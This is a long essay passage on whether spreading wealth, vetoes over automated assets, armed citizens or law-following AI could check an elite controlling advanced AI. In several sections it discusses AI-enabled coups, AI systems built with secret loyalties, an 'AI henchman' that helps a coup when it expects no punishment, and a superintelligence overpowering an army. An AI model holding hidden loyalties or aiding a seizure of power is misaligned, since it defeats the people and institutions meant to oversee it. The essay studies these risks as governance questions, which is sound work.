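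According to the published version of *Stock Ownership and Political Behavior*, the vote for right-of-centre parties rose by 1.7 to 2.7 percentage points in the affected areas. Lower taxes can't have been much of a motive, since a cut of one percentage point would have saved a new shareholder about 60 cents a year. Kaustia and colleagues think it more likely that owning listed shares led people to pay attention to the stock market and see political issues as investors do. They also found some evidence that turnout rose.

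Jha and Shayo (2019), in *Valuing Peace*, ran an experiment before Israel's 2015 election. They recruited 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters and randomly assigned 1,036 of them to receive Israeli or Palestinian financial assets worth $50 or $100, which they could trade for up to seven weeks. In the control group, 36% voted for right-wing parties sceptical of peace talks and 25% for left-wing parties that favoured them. Among those assigned assets, the right's share was four to five percentage points lower and the left's was four to six points higher.

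The participants were not voting only to protect their investments, since the effect was at least as large among those whose assets the researchers had cashed out before election day. The effect was still present a year later. People who had traded knew more about the market and expected greater economic benefits from peace. The $50 stake changed votes almost as much as the $100 stake.

Owning shares moved Finns to the right and Israelis to the left, so it does not always push people in the same political direction. It seems to change their politics by changing what they pay attention to. Even a small stake might therefore have an effect, but the Israelis had an incentive to follow their assets and make a decision every week. A citizen with a permanent claim on a national fund might ignore it for years.

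The Finnish result is also a problem for the idea that broad ownership checks elites. Small shareholders who vote for lower taxes on capital save very little themselves but benefit large owners considerably. In Israel too, opinions on redistribution moved slightly to the right, if they moved at all.

Both experiments took place in working democracies, where governments accept the result of a vote. Jha's earlier research on the English Revolution comes closer to a struggle over who rules. It linked share ownership to support for Parliament against the king, but the shareholders he studied were members of Parliament, who already had considerable power.

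### Attaching a veto to the stake

Some proposals, like the "kill switch" that Trammell and Ho describe, would let citizens withhold capital itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) include a short proposal of this kind in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper mostly about national security. They warn that a government could later withhold any wealth it distributes. They argue that a more durable approach would give each citizen a unique key to a portion of the country's computing power, which only that citizen could activate or lease to others.

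The forum post *Automation and political power* proposes giving citizens a collective veto over automated assets. Every asset would contain a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that banks already use to protect cryptographic keys, and would need regular authorisation to keep running. Each citizen's authorisation would be active by default. A special body would check that enough citizens, for example 75%, had not revoked theirs, and the assets would stop if too many had.

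At that threshold, just over a quarter of citizens could halt production. This is a demanding target, since nonviolent campaigns in the 1990s involved an average of only 2.7% of the population at their peak. But revoking an authorisation is much easier than joining a march. Someone who revokes also loses nothing until enough others have done the same, whereas a striker loses pay from the first day.

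Individual keys would work more gradually. If a tenth of citizens withheld their computing power, a tenth of the citizens' portion would stop, and nobody would need to count votes. The danger is that poor people without wages would need the income from leasing their keys and might sign them away for decades, as many Russians sold their vouchers for quick cash.

A shutdown would hurt ordinary people too, and a rich elite with private stockpiles could hold out longer. A sensible system would probably keep food, water and hospitals running and stop production that mattered more to the elite. Owners would then try to get as much of their business as possible exempted from the shutdown.

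Acemoglu and colleagues' model does not include a veto, but it can be used to estimate roughly how powerful a veto would have to be. In the case where repression costs a fifth of output, owners can expect to keep 76% of output if they repress and 31% if they redistribute. To make redistribution the better choice for owners, citizens would have to shut down about 60% of the output owners would otherwise keep, for as long as the repression lasted, which is far more than they could do with a veto over a few data centres.

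### Who would control the off switch?

A cryptographic lock works only if the machine is built as specified. The few companies that design and manufacture most advanced chips would have to put the locks in and leave no secret way around them. Independent inspectors, including some whom the government could not dismiss, would have to check samples from the factories and the data centres. They would also need to look for unregistered facilities, because an elite with enough machines outside the system could ignore the veto.

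The body that counts authorisations would be an obvious target. Citizens would need proof that it had recorded their choice, but the government must not learn who had revoked, or it could punish them. Online voting has the same difficulty. Somebody must also keep the list of eligible citizens, and a government could add fake names to it. If 30% of a country's 200 million adults revoked, the government would have to invent 40 million people to bring active authorisations back up to 75%. Taking over the counting body would be far easier, so several rival organisations would need to count separately.

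The default setting matters as much as the threshold. If authorisations stay active until people revoke them, a government can defeat the veto by cutting off the network or locking people out of their accounts so that they can't revoke them. If authorisations lapse unless people renew them, the same tactics would stop the machines, but an ordinary network failure or apathy could stop them too. As a compromise, authorisations might last for several months, which would give engineers time to repair a fault but would also let a usurper keep using the machines until the authorisations expired.

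Governments would reasonably want an emergency override, since a hostile state might steal keys or spread panic to shut down its rival's economy. *The benevolence of the butcher* proposes a similar shared key but admits that it would probably work only within a single country, which leaves the system exposed to pressure from abroad. Yet anyone who could use the override alone would have the power that the veto was supposed to take away. Requiring several independent institutions to approve its use would help only while they remained independent.

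The armed forces are the hardest case, because no government is likely to accept an army that stops working when a quarter of the country's citizens withdraw their permission, least of all during a war. But if military machines are exempt, whoever commands them can seize the data centres and start replacing the locked hardware. Citizens would keep their leverage until the replacements were ready, which might take months or years if the locks were built deep into the chips.

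## What could an armed citizenry do against automated forces?

If citizens have no veto over an army's machines, they would need another way to make its commanders hesitate. Supporters of an armed citizenry think privately held weapons could do this. Whether they could depends partly on the weapons, but more on who can keep making them.

### Why numbers might stop mattering

Smith (2014), in *Drones will cause an upheaval of society like we haven't seen in 700 years*, gave a pessimistic answer before cheap armed drones were common. He argued that ordinary people owe much of their power to the gun. A farmer with two weeks' training could shoot a nobleman who had trained for war all his life, so victory went to whoever could motivate the most people. Tanks and bombers did not change this, because they cost so much that guerrillas with AK-47s can make a long war unaffordable. In his account,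 even Stalin and Mao had to win over enough people to stay in power.

Smith expects this to end when a robot army costs less than human infantry at any scale. An elite could then ignore public opinion, because its robot soldiers would have no opinions. Redistribution would also fail, since the rich would have their own armies and would refuse to pay the taxes. He imagines the rich living in guarded enclaves while robots hold the farms and mines and everyone else goes hungry outside.

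His history is oversimplified, since absolute monarchs ruled much of Europe long after muskets arrived, but his prediction about robots doesn't depend on that history.

In a more recent version of the argument, information matters as much as machines. A crowd is safe partly because the police can't identify and arrest everyone in it. If surveillance can identify each dissenter and machines can make the arrests, a government can deal with a mass protest one person at a time. Rulers have often policed a restless region with troops from elsewhere, and machines would let them do the same everywhere. A lone hacker or saboteur might still do serious damage, so the power to disrupt would pass from crowds to a few skilled people.

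Recent wars show how much information can matter. In June 2025 Israel killed many of Iran's senior military commanders in the first hours of an air campaign because its intelligence services knew where to find them.

### Cheap drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best available test of Smith's point about cost. Its typical weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that an operator steers into a target using video from its camera. Ukraine began using these drones in large numbers in 2023, when it was short of artillery shells. The online journal Just Security puts their price at $300 to $400, roughly a tenth of what a Western artillery shell can cost. Larger models with ten-inch propellers sell for 10,000 to 35,000 hryvnias (very roughly $230 to $800), according to vctr.media's *The Hidden Costs of FPV Production* (2026).

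Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* reports that Ukraine's production of military drones rose from 800,000 in 2023 to 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, while the United States made about 100,000 combat drones a year. Both that article and *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units* (Wall, 2026) give Ukraine's target for 2026 as 7 million.

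Claims about capacity, meaning what factories could make with enough orders, are higher still. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) puts it at more than 8 million FPV drones a year. TechRadar reports that President Zelensky has claimed 10 million drones of all kinds. The council also attributes 60% of Russian losses to FPV drones. These figures may be too high, since they come from a government at war that is seeking foreign money for its drone industry.

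Armed drones have become very cheap, as Smith predicted, but they have not replaced soldiers. Most still need an operator, and both armies still need infantry to hold ground. Drones have also helped the weaker side, because one that costs a few hundred dollars can destroy a tank that costs millions. Rudyard Kipling described a similar imbalance in an 1886 poem, in which a British officer with "two thousand pounds of education" is killed by an Afghan's "ten-rupee jezail", a type of musket.

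### Small groups or factory owners?

Nearly anyone can afford one drone, but a war uses up enormous numbers of them. Ukraine produced about 11,000 a day in 2025. If a million citizens each kept a drone at home, their combined stock would last about three months at that rate.

Drones also go out of date quickly, because each side keeps finding new ways to jam or shoot down the other's. One stored for two years might not work at all. Grey Dynamics' *Ukraine’s Drone Economy* describes how Ukrainian units report malfunctions straight to the manufacturers, which has cut the time needed to revise a design from months to weeks.

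Ukraine's more than 160 makers of FPV drones depend heavily on the state, although they look like the dispersed industry that an armed citizenry would need. Military units earn points for confirmed hits and exchange them for equipment through a government program. By April 2026, 95% of drone units were using the program, and it had delivered over 181,000 drones and other systems that year, worth $310 million, or an average of about $1,700 each.

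The companies also depend on China. Ukraine once imported 99% of its drones whole from China and now assembles 99% of them itself, according to an interview in ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones*, but many components still come from abroad. RUSI (2025), a British defence think tank, finds that China dominates the production of sensors, simpler chips and the magnets in drone motors. The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group, adds that Russia has the advantage in financing and scale. Ukraine has an army, a budget and rich allies, and it still cannot do without foreign suppliers. A citizens' militia would find it much harder.

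Communications networks are another weak point. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his company's Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. If a rebel force relied on a commercial network, the owner could refuse it service, or a government could order the owner to do so.

Rebels elsewhere have gained from cheap drones, at least for a while. In late 2023 armed groups in Myanmar used modified commercial drones to help overrun more than a hundred army posts. The army then acquired large numbers of drones, mostly from China, and by 2025 it was retaking towns. Syrian rebels did better in 2024, when their drones helped them overthrow Bashar al-Assad in less than two weeks. But they had spent years building workshops in a province they governed, and many of Assad's conscripts had stopped fighting, which automated soldiers would be less likely to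 do.

Cheap drones seem to favour small groups at first, and then whoever controls the factories and suppliers. Full autonomy would make this worse by removing the limit that made the rifle an equaliser. One person can fire only one rifle at a time, so a rich man has to persuade others to fight for him. But someone with $100 billion could buy 250 million drones at $400 each, and fully autonomous ones would need no operators. An equal right to own armed drones would therefore distribute force about as unequally as wealth, so an armed citizenry of this kind would need broad ownership first.

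### Is it harder to hold a country than to win a battle?

The main reply to the pessimists is that an army can win every battle and still fail to control the population, because control requires somebody to patrol the streets and persuade people to cooperate. The United States spent about $2.3 trillion on the war in Afghanistan, by Brown University's estimate, and the Taliban still returned to power. Israel's twelve days of bombing in Iran destroyed missiles and killed generals but left the government in power.

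That takes a lot of soldiers. RAND Corporation analyst James Quinlivan found in 1995 that difficult campaigns such as those in Malaya and Northern Ireland had needed about 20 soldiers and police officers for every 1,000 inhabitants. The same ratio in the United States would require 6.8 million, more than three times the country's active-duty troops and police officers combined.

Robots might make such a force affordable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) puts the price of the best humanoid robots at about $100,000. At that price, 6.8 million would cost $680 billion, less than the United States spends on its armed forces in a year. The paper also estimates that the price could fall by 97.5% if production grew to a billion robots a year, which would bring the total down to about $17 billion. No robot on sale today could police a hostile city, but if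 one could, the need for so many soldiers would no longer protect the population.

The reply is stronger where it relies on rulers needing people's cooperation, because robots are no better than soldiers at persuading people that a government is legitimate. But an elite that no longer needed people's work or taxes, and wanted only minerals, energy and data centres, could guard the places that supplied them and leave the cities alone.

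Mines, ports and power lines might still be difficult to guard, because they are spread over large areas and are easy to damage. An elite might find it cheaper to make a deal. In the Niger Delta, armed groups cut Nigeria's oil output by at least a quarter at the height of their campaign. In 2009 the government offered an amnesty, and it later paid monthly stipends to about 30,000 former fighters. As in Oman, rulers made concessions to people whose labour they hardly needed. But the stipends went to the fighters, while most people in the Delta stayed poor and lived with the crime and oil theft that followed.

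A deal also depends on the elite being unwilling to kill or expel everyone who lives near the sites. In 1904 the Herero people of what is now Namibia took up rifles against German rule, and the German army killed most of them. The colony's governor, Theodor Leutwein, had objected to destroying them, partly because the colony needed their labour. Advanced AI would remove that reason for sparing people, because machines could do the work.

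### Could private technology keep pace?

Gun-rights writers often assume that citizens can still deter a more powerful government. GunsAmerica's *The AI War Is Here, Only the Armed Will Remain Free* (2025) predicts that AI will destroy jobs and that governments will respond with surveillance, censorship and dependency. It argues that a society that gives up the means to defend itself will lose leverage as well as liberty, and calls the right to bear arms "humanity's great and only equalizer". The article doesn't explain how a gun would stop a swarm of drones. It ends by inviting readers to buy and sell guns on the company's website. Smith had already suggested that members of the National Rifle Association ask themselves whether they would be among the "Robot Lords" or "one of the rest".

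A better argument is that civilians could own the new weapons too. Ukraine's drone industry grew partly out of hobbyists' workshops and still uses many commercial parts. MacAskill and Moorhouse think drones may favour attack over defence, because a swarm currently costs much less to build than to stop. If so, citizens could deter an elite without matching its forces, as long as they could destroy things it valued, much as a country with a small nuclear arsenal can deter one with a large arsenal.

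But the same advantage would help anyone who wanted to attack, including the elite and any reckless group among the citizens. If striking first gives an advantage, two armed factions that distrust each other might each attack for fear that the other will do so first. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that a future swarm with one lethal, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth could fit in a single large aircraft hangar. Nobody has built such a swarm, but if it became possible, a society that let thousands of groups own one would need every group to show restraint.

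They recommend spreading access to frontier AI among many parties and placing data centres in several democratic countries. Neither recommendation involves giving people weapons.

### What could be distributed?

"Armed citizenry" can mean several arrangements, and they differ mainly in who gives the orders and who provides the supplies.

| What people would hold | Who could order its use | What it would need from others |
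|---|---|---|
| Small arms | Each owner | Ammunition |
| Private drones | Each owner | Parts, software and radio links |
| A place in a militia | Its officers, under the government | Training and heavier weapons |
| Regional forces | A regional government | Money and an arms industry |
| A share in commanding an automated force | Several bodies together | Honest manufacturers and inspectors |

Small arms could deter human police, gangs or paramilitaries from abusing people locally, because raids on armed households are dangerous. They would do much less to deter a government from sending robots, since it would risk only money. Guns also do great harm in peacetime. Almost 47,000 Americans died from gunshots in 2023, more than half of them by suicide.

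Privately owned drones could threaten leaders personally, as well as expensive equipment that is hard to move. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked bombers at Russian air bases far from the front with 117 small drones, but its security service needed about a year and a half to prepare. Criminals use drones too, and Mexican cartels have dropped explosives from them on police officers and villages. A drone that could kill a dictator could just as easily kill a judge or an opposition candidate, and if nobody knew who had sent it, the threat of retaliation would not deter the sender.

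A militia on the Swiss model is more disciplined. Switzerland conscripts its men, trains them for a few months, calls them back for refresher courses and lets them keep their army rifles at home. Such a force can inflict heavy losses on an invader, and a government might hesitate to order part-time soldiers to attack their own neighbours.

A state can still send militia members to attack communities other than their own. During the general strike of 1918, the Swiss government deployed about 95,000 troops, many from rural areas, against workers in the cities. In Geneva in 1932, army recruits fired on a crowd of anti-fascist demonstrators and killed 13 people. A militia also stops being a check if the state no longer needs it to fight, because the state can then cut the militia's budget or leave it with obsolete weapons.

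Regional forces have their own budgets and commanders, so they could resist a central government for longer than armed citizens could. But they can also oppress people. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a school in Little Rock. President Eisenhower then took command of the Guard and sent in the regular army.

The greatest danger of arming citizens is civil war. After the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, Yugoslavia gave each of its republics a territorial defence force. Slovenia used its force to win independence in 1991 after ten days of fighting. In Bosnia, where Serbs, Croats and Bosniaks lived side by side, the local units split along ethnic lines and fought one another in a war that killed about 100,000 people.

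The remaining option is a single automated army whose use would require the agreement of several bodies, such as parliament, the courts and regional governments. Citizens would share command of it through these bodies. This would make it much harder for one commander to turn the army on the public, without putting more weapons into circulation. But it could delay a response to a real attack, and it would fail if the manufacturer had built in a way to bypass the required approvals. It also changes the purpose of the proposal, since citizens would be trying to control the state's forces rather than preparing to fight them.

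### Control of the state's own forces

Many researchers who worry about AI-assisted coups think this kind of control matters more than private arms. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025), an interview with the AI researcher, covers three threats. Someone could subvert an army that has become automated, a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on his power. Developers might also give AI systems secret loyalties, which would make any of these plots hard to detect.

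Any law that lets citizens own armed robots also makes it easier for a private group to build an army. Today a billionaire who assembled thousands of armed machines would soon attract the government's attention, and he would have no legal right to keep them. If citizens had a general right to own such weapons, officials would have to decide when a collection had become an army.

Weapons also do little against a gradual takeover. In an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar describes a scenario in which the United States still holds elections. Political parties use AI systems to choose their candidates, and the companies that run those systems bias them towards candidates who support the companies. Nobody has a job, so people vote for whoever offers the best benefits, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Most voters are growing richer and have no obvious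 moment to rebel.

### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents (systems that act on someone's behalf) to refuse illegal orders, as human soldiers and officials can. The agents would also refuse to use illegal means to carry out legal orders. The law would bar agents without this design from certain government jobs, much as criminal convictions bar people from some posts today.

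An "AI henchman" follows the law only to keep its user out of trouble, so it would help with a coup if it predicted that the coup would succeed and that nobody would ever punish the user. Human officials have reasons of their own to refuse, including their consciences and the fear of prison, since courts may punish the person who carried out a government's order even if they never punish the government.

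The proposal would impose duties on AI agents without giving them the full rights of a legal person. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) looks for precedents in existing law, including Spanish law. A machine's legal category matters less for preventing coups than whether it refuses unlawful orders. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments should verify, before giving agents any power, that they obey the law even when instructed not to.

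Building machines to refuse orders to fire on civilians could, if it worked, be safer than relying on soldiers to refuse. *Liberty by Design* claims that most soldiers would never fire on civilians, even under a direct order, but Chinese soldiers did so in Beijing in 1989. A commander who finds one unit unwilling can look for another, but that wouldn't help him if every machine reliably refused.

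Laws leave room for judgment, which makes it hard to design machines that follow them. Designers would have to choose, for example, whether a machine follows a law's literal wording or its purpose. Knowledge of the law is unlikely to be the main obstacle. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that OpenAI's o3 model earned several A+ grades in law school exams in 2025, whereas GPT-3.5 had earned no better than a B in 2022.

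The law of war forbids attacks that would harm civilians excessively compared with the expected military advantage, and nobody has found a formula for that comparison. An automated weapon with loose standards would kill civilians unlawfully. If its standards were too strict, it might fail to fire on a lawful target and leave its own side exposed, so generals would press for an override. A narrower rule against using force to close parliament or stop an election would be easier to write, and it would prohibit much of what a coup requires.

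Even that rule could be hard to apply in time. South Korea's constitution allows the president to declare martial law in a national emergency, and President Yoon claimed to be using that power in December 2024. The Constitutional Court took four months to find that he had acted unlawfully, but a robot outside the parliament building would have had to apply the rule on the night of the declaration.

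### Who controls the rules?

A would-be dictator might also change the law first. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. The government had already arrested the Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, and stormtroopers surrounded the building during the vote. A machine that accepted the Act as valid would have obeyed the dictatorship from then on. To make it reject the Act, its designers would have had to decide in advance when it should stop obeying a government, which is a great deal of power to give them.

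Divided command would make it harder for one person to exploit such weaknesses. From 1959 to 1963, Britain hosted American Thor nuclear missiles that could be launched only if a British and an American officer each turned a key. In an automated army, control of the software would have to be divided as well as control of orders, since anyone who could update the machines alone could remove the requirement for anyone else's approval. Using AI systems from several developers would also help, because if every unit ran a copy of the same system, one secret loyalty could corrupt the whole army at once.

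The bodies that hold the keys also need to understand what the army is doing. Hadshar points out that today's checks and balances evolved to work at human speed, and among other measures, she favours giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems. *Liberty by Design* suggests that legislatures and courts use AI to oversee an automated executive, with people making the final decisions. Without AI, a committee with a few dozen staff might face an executive with the equivalent of millions of workers. Equal access would help less, though, if one company supplied every branch or if the executive could cut the others off.

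Independent auditors could test AI systems for secret loyalties before the government used them. But Hadshar worries that some of these measures would only move power from one group to another. Audits that stop a company from planning a coup would also find any hidden safeguard a well-meaning company had added to disable its systems if the government misused them. Government supervision of AI companies makes a company coup less likely but gives officials more power to abuse. A shutdown mechanism openly controlled by several public bodies would be easier to justify than one hidden by a company, but a government planning a coup would know about it and try to disable it first.

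Auditors and legislators also need someone to act on what they find. If they discovered that the president's machines were loyal to him personally, they could publish the evidence and order the machines to stand down, but the machines would not obey. Regional forces with separate suppliers and software would then be valuable, even though they carry a risk of civil war.

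## Under what conditions would dispersed wealth and force stay dispersed?

Regional forces could restrain a disloyal central army only if the two were not too unequal, and the same goes for citizens' weapons and shares. A society might start with wealth and force widely spread and see both gather in a few hands within years, without anyone breaking a law. Writers on AI, conflict and inequality have suggested several conditions for preventing this, although nobody seems to have set them all out together:

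- No single AI system or weapon can defeat all the others combined.
- Enough of the majority can act together when it matters.
- Small holdings of capital grow about as fast as large ones.
- Defending is not much harder than attacking.
- Foreign rivals do not punish a country for spreading power.

Even if all five held, the majority could still use its power to rob or oppress everyone else.

### Could one AI system defeat all the others?

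The forum post *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that whoever controls artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, could defeat any opposition. In its example, an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs the first such system and decides to seize power. The president could order the army to capture the data centres, but the AI would defeat the army, and Congress would have even less power to stop the official. The outcome would be the same whether or not the country had been a democracy.

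The post describes two ways that wealth and force might stay dispersed. One is a superintelligence that protects civil liberties even against its owners. It would pose the same difficulties as any machine that refuses orders, and nobody could correct a mistake in its design. The other is slow progress in AI, provided that people share control of it widely at every step and each new generation is too weak to overpower all the copies of the previous one combined.

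The second condition is strict, as a rough calculation shows. If a developer ran a new AI system on a fifth of the world's computing power and everyone else ran the previous generation on the rest, the new system could outmatch all the others combined if it got more than four times as much out of each chip. If only a quarter of the others' computing power opposed it, any improvement would be enough.

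*On democratizing ASI to preserve civil liberties*, a later post by the same author, turns the two conditions into a plan. Everyone receives a personal AI assistant that is well short of superintelligent. Developers then make a small improvement, give it to everyone and repeat. A developer that kept an improvement to itself would risk a conflict it could not win against the rest of the world. The author gives this plan a 1–10% chance of working and would rather pause development. The plan also needs much of what a pause would need, including a binding international agreement, monitoring of AI chips and a way to shut down a rogue developer's data centres.

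One commenter on *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* found its title too strong. Dozens of serious developers in rival countries are competing, and people inside an organisation often leak or sabotage an illegitimate plan. Military superiority does not guarantee control of a country, as the American defeat in Afghanistan showed. The United States did not take over the world when it was the only country with nuclear weapons, from 1945 to 1949.

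These are good reasons to doubt that an early lead would be decisive. As the commenter points out, an AI equivalent to a large staff of brilliant researchers in a data centre would still depend on its host country for electricity and workers. But most of these reasons assume that the plotters need people, so they would no longer hold once robots could run the power stations and patrol the streets.

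### How decisive is superior force?

Most conflicts are less one-sided than the DARPA example, and the weaker side has some chance of winning. Economists describe that chance with a contest success function. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, examined the standard version, which the economist Gordon Tullock had used to study lobbying. If citizens bring force *F* to a fight and an elite brings *G*, the citizens win with probability

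*F*ᵐ/(*F*ᵐ + *G*ᵐ)

The exponent *m* measures how much an advantage in force improves the odds of winning. A side with twice its opponent's force has odds of two to one if *m* is 1 and four to one if *m* is 2. As *m* grows without limit, the larger force becomes certain to win, as in the Lanchester equations, a classic model of battle.

Suppose the elite now has 20 units of force and the citizens have 80. All of the elite's machines follow orders, but only part of the citizens' force joins the fight.

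| Share of citizens' force that mobilises | Chance of winning, *m* = 1 | *m* = 2 | *m* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | 10% | 1% | Under 1% |
| 10% | 29% | 14% | 6% |
| 25% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% | 80% | 89% |
| 100% | 80% | 94% | 98% |

If a tenth of the citizens' force mobilises, they have 8 units against 20 and will probably lose, even though they hold four fifths of the country's force. They need to mobilise a quarter of their force for even odds. The first row uses the average peak participation in nonviolent campaigns in the 1990s. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, owners would prefer cheap repression unless a revolt could defeat it more than 61% of the time. At *m* = 2, a revolt would need nearly a third of the citizens' force to pass that threshold.

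Automation might make it easier for citizens to mobilise, because their drones could join a fight while they stayed at home. But the drones could fight only while their software and radio links worked, and the elite would attack those first.

Hirshleifer also studied a formula in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two forces instead of their ratio. He thought the ratio suited an open battlefield where both sides have full information and weapons never lose their effectiveness, and the difference suited wars in which the losers can hide, information is poor and the winners get tired. Under the difference formula, a side that doesn't fight still keeps part of the prize. In one of his examples, the side that values the prize four times as much as the other commits about 66 units of force, while the other commits none and keeps about 7% of the prize. Citizens living comfortably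 on dividends might submit in the same way if they cared much less about power than the elite did.

AI could make superior force more decisive. Better surveillance would make it harder for the losing side to hide, and machines that don't tire would leave the winning side less exhausted by the fight. This would hurt a majority that could not mobilise.

An advantage can also grow from one conflict to the next. Hirshleifer argued in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (2000) that because winning once makes a side more likely to win again, one side will probably dominate in the long run unless decisiveness (*m*) is fairly low. Suppose two sides fight repeatedly with the resources they hold, and after each fight all resources are divided in proportion to their chances of winning. At *m* = 2, a division of 60 to 40 becomes 69 to 31, then 84 to 16, then 96 to 4. At *m* = 1 it stays at 60 to 40, and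 below 1 it moves towards equality.

Hirshleifer's *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) adds that a balance without a ruler requires incomes above the minimum needed to survive. People without wages or capital might fall below that minimum before anyone attacked them.

Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, reached a more hopeful result by treating each side as a group of individuals who would each rather leave the fighting to others. The balance could then survive even with *m* above 1, although it became easier to upset. But this free-riding would still weaken the citizens and not an elite with an automated army, so citizens can take little reassurance from the result.

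### Can millions of people keep up with a few?

Even citizens who would fight in an emergency might not keep up their strength in ordinary years. *Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan, 2024) models many families that compete for resources and invest in power, which wears away over time. The winner depends on differences in power, as in Hirshleifer's second formula. Small societies can remain equal, but in sufficiently large ones, one or a few families always end up with the power unless something restrains the competition.

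The formula helps explain why. If a family's chance of winning is *p*, the benefit of slightly more power is proportional to

*p*(1 − *p*)

When two rivals have chances of 60% and 40%, the benefit is 0.24 for both, so the leader has no extra reason to invest. With ten equal rivals, it is 0.09 for each. If one of them gets ahead and has a 20% chance, its benefit rises to 0.16, while the benefit for each of the other nine falls to about 0.08. The leader then has about twice as much reason to invest as anyone else, and the others become discouraged.

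Papazyan allows the players to be groups as well as individuals, so one possible remedy is for millions of citizens to organise into a few regions, unions or parties, each large enough to have a reason to stay strong. But he presents his result as an explanation of the "iron law of oligarchy", the sociologist Robert Michels's claim that a few people end up running every large organisation, so the leaders of these groups could become a new elite.

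### How fast could an elite pull ahead?

The example of 20 units against 80 also assumes that the shares stay fixed. If an elite owns a share *s* of all capital and its holdings grow faster than everyone else's by *d* a year, it will own half after

ln[(1 − *s*)/*s*]/*d* years

An elite that starts with 20% of wealth, and whose wealth grows 10 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, reaches half in about 14 years. With a gap of 50 points, which would require explosive economic growth, it takes about three years. If force follows wealth, the danger comes earlier, because an elite with a third of the total can match citizens who mobilise half of what they have.

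| Growth gap, percentage points a year | Years until the elite owns a third | Years until it owns half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 139 |
| 4 | 17 | 35 |
| 10 | 7 | 14 |
| 50 | 1.4 | 3 |

The elite's wealth can grow faster than other citizens' even if everyone earns the same return. If capital earns 6% and the elite reinvests everything, its wealth grows 6% a year, while citizens without wages who spend four points of their return on living expenses see theirs grow 2%. The Federal Reserve's estimates imply a similar gap in the United States, where the wealth of the richest 1% of households grew about four points faster than everyone else's in the year to the third quarter of 2025. One year of rising share prices doesn't establish a trend, but if that gap persisted, the richest 1%'s share of net worth, now just under a third, would reach half in about 18 years.

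Redistribution could keep each group's share of capital steady. To hold the elite's share at 20%, the state would have to transfer 8% of the elite's capital to citizens every year if the gap were 10 points, and 40% if it were 50. If companies gave a citizens' fund new stock equal to 1% of their existing stock each year, they would offset a gap of only slightly more than one point.

*Nice-ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, another forum post, is more pessimistic about property rights. It describes a gradual transition in which the Earth is a protected zone and something like property survives, but AI systems and digital copies of human minds trade in ways too fast and complicated for ordinary people. It still predicts that ordinary people will die out within a few decades, but only as a moderately confident guess.

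Households could start competing for capital before AI replaces any workers. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that expect AI to take over all human labour at an unknown date. When this happens, wages go to whoever controls the AI, and each household controls an amount proportional to its capital at the time, raised to the power *λ*. If *λ* is 0, every household gets the same amount, and if it is 1, a household with twice the capital gets twice as much.

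Control becomes much more concentrated as *λ* rises. If the richest 1% owned 20% of all capital and everyone else owned equal amounts, the 1% would control 20% of AI labour at *λ* = 1 but 86% at *λ* = 2. Maresca thinks *λ* may well be significantly greater than 1.

Households respond by saving more, but because they all do so, none gains on the others and all consume less. At *λ* = 1, one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. People accept a low return on capital because owning capital also gives them a claim on future AI labour. Lenders give up that claim, so they demand more interest.

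The interest rates deserve less weight than the mechanism because Maresca takes the dates from forecasters who follow AI closely, and acknowledges that most households probably don't share their expectations. The model also leaves out one way the race could increase inequality, which is that people who spend all they earn can't save more, whatever they expect. A government could weaken the incentive to race by guaranteeing in advance that everyone would receive an equal share of AI labour, if people believed the promise.

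### Is concentrated power safer when attack is easy?

Spreading force is dangerous if a few people can use their weapons to kill millions. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, a forum post, starts from the possibility that advanced AI will make such weapons cheap. An attacker could release two engineered diseases at once, while defenders would have to prepare for every disease they could think of. Mutual deterrence can work between a few governments, but it breaks down as more people acquire these weapons.

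If a million people each had a one-in-a-million chance of using such a weapon in a given year, the chance that at least one of them would use it would be about 63%. With nine holders, the number of countries that have nuclear weapons, the chance would be about nine in a million.

The post therefore tentatively proposes that a few governments control the most dangerous capabilities. It suggests that most people might still live well, because AI would make supporting them very cheap and at least some rulers would be generous. Those rulers could protect everyone else by threatening retaliation, much as North Korea deters the United States with nuclear weapons.

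A commenter rejected this almost entirely, arguing that powerful people may want to dominate others more than they want to help them, and that North Korea's weapons protect a regime whose citizens have nothing to threaten it with. The commenter thinks the masses were protected by their ability to do harm and never by their economic value, since even slaves who mined diamonds were valuable. A small group with cheap weapons could hurt the strongest powers without being able to defeat them, which the commenter considers desirable.

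In China, armed revolt let people replace a ruler but did not give them a lasting say in government. The country had gunpowder from the ninth century, and a peasant-born rebel founded the Ming dynasty in 1368, but China remained a monarchy until 1912.

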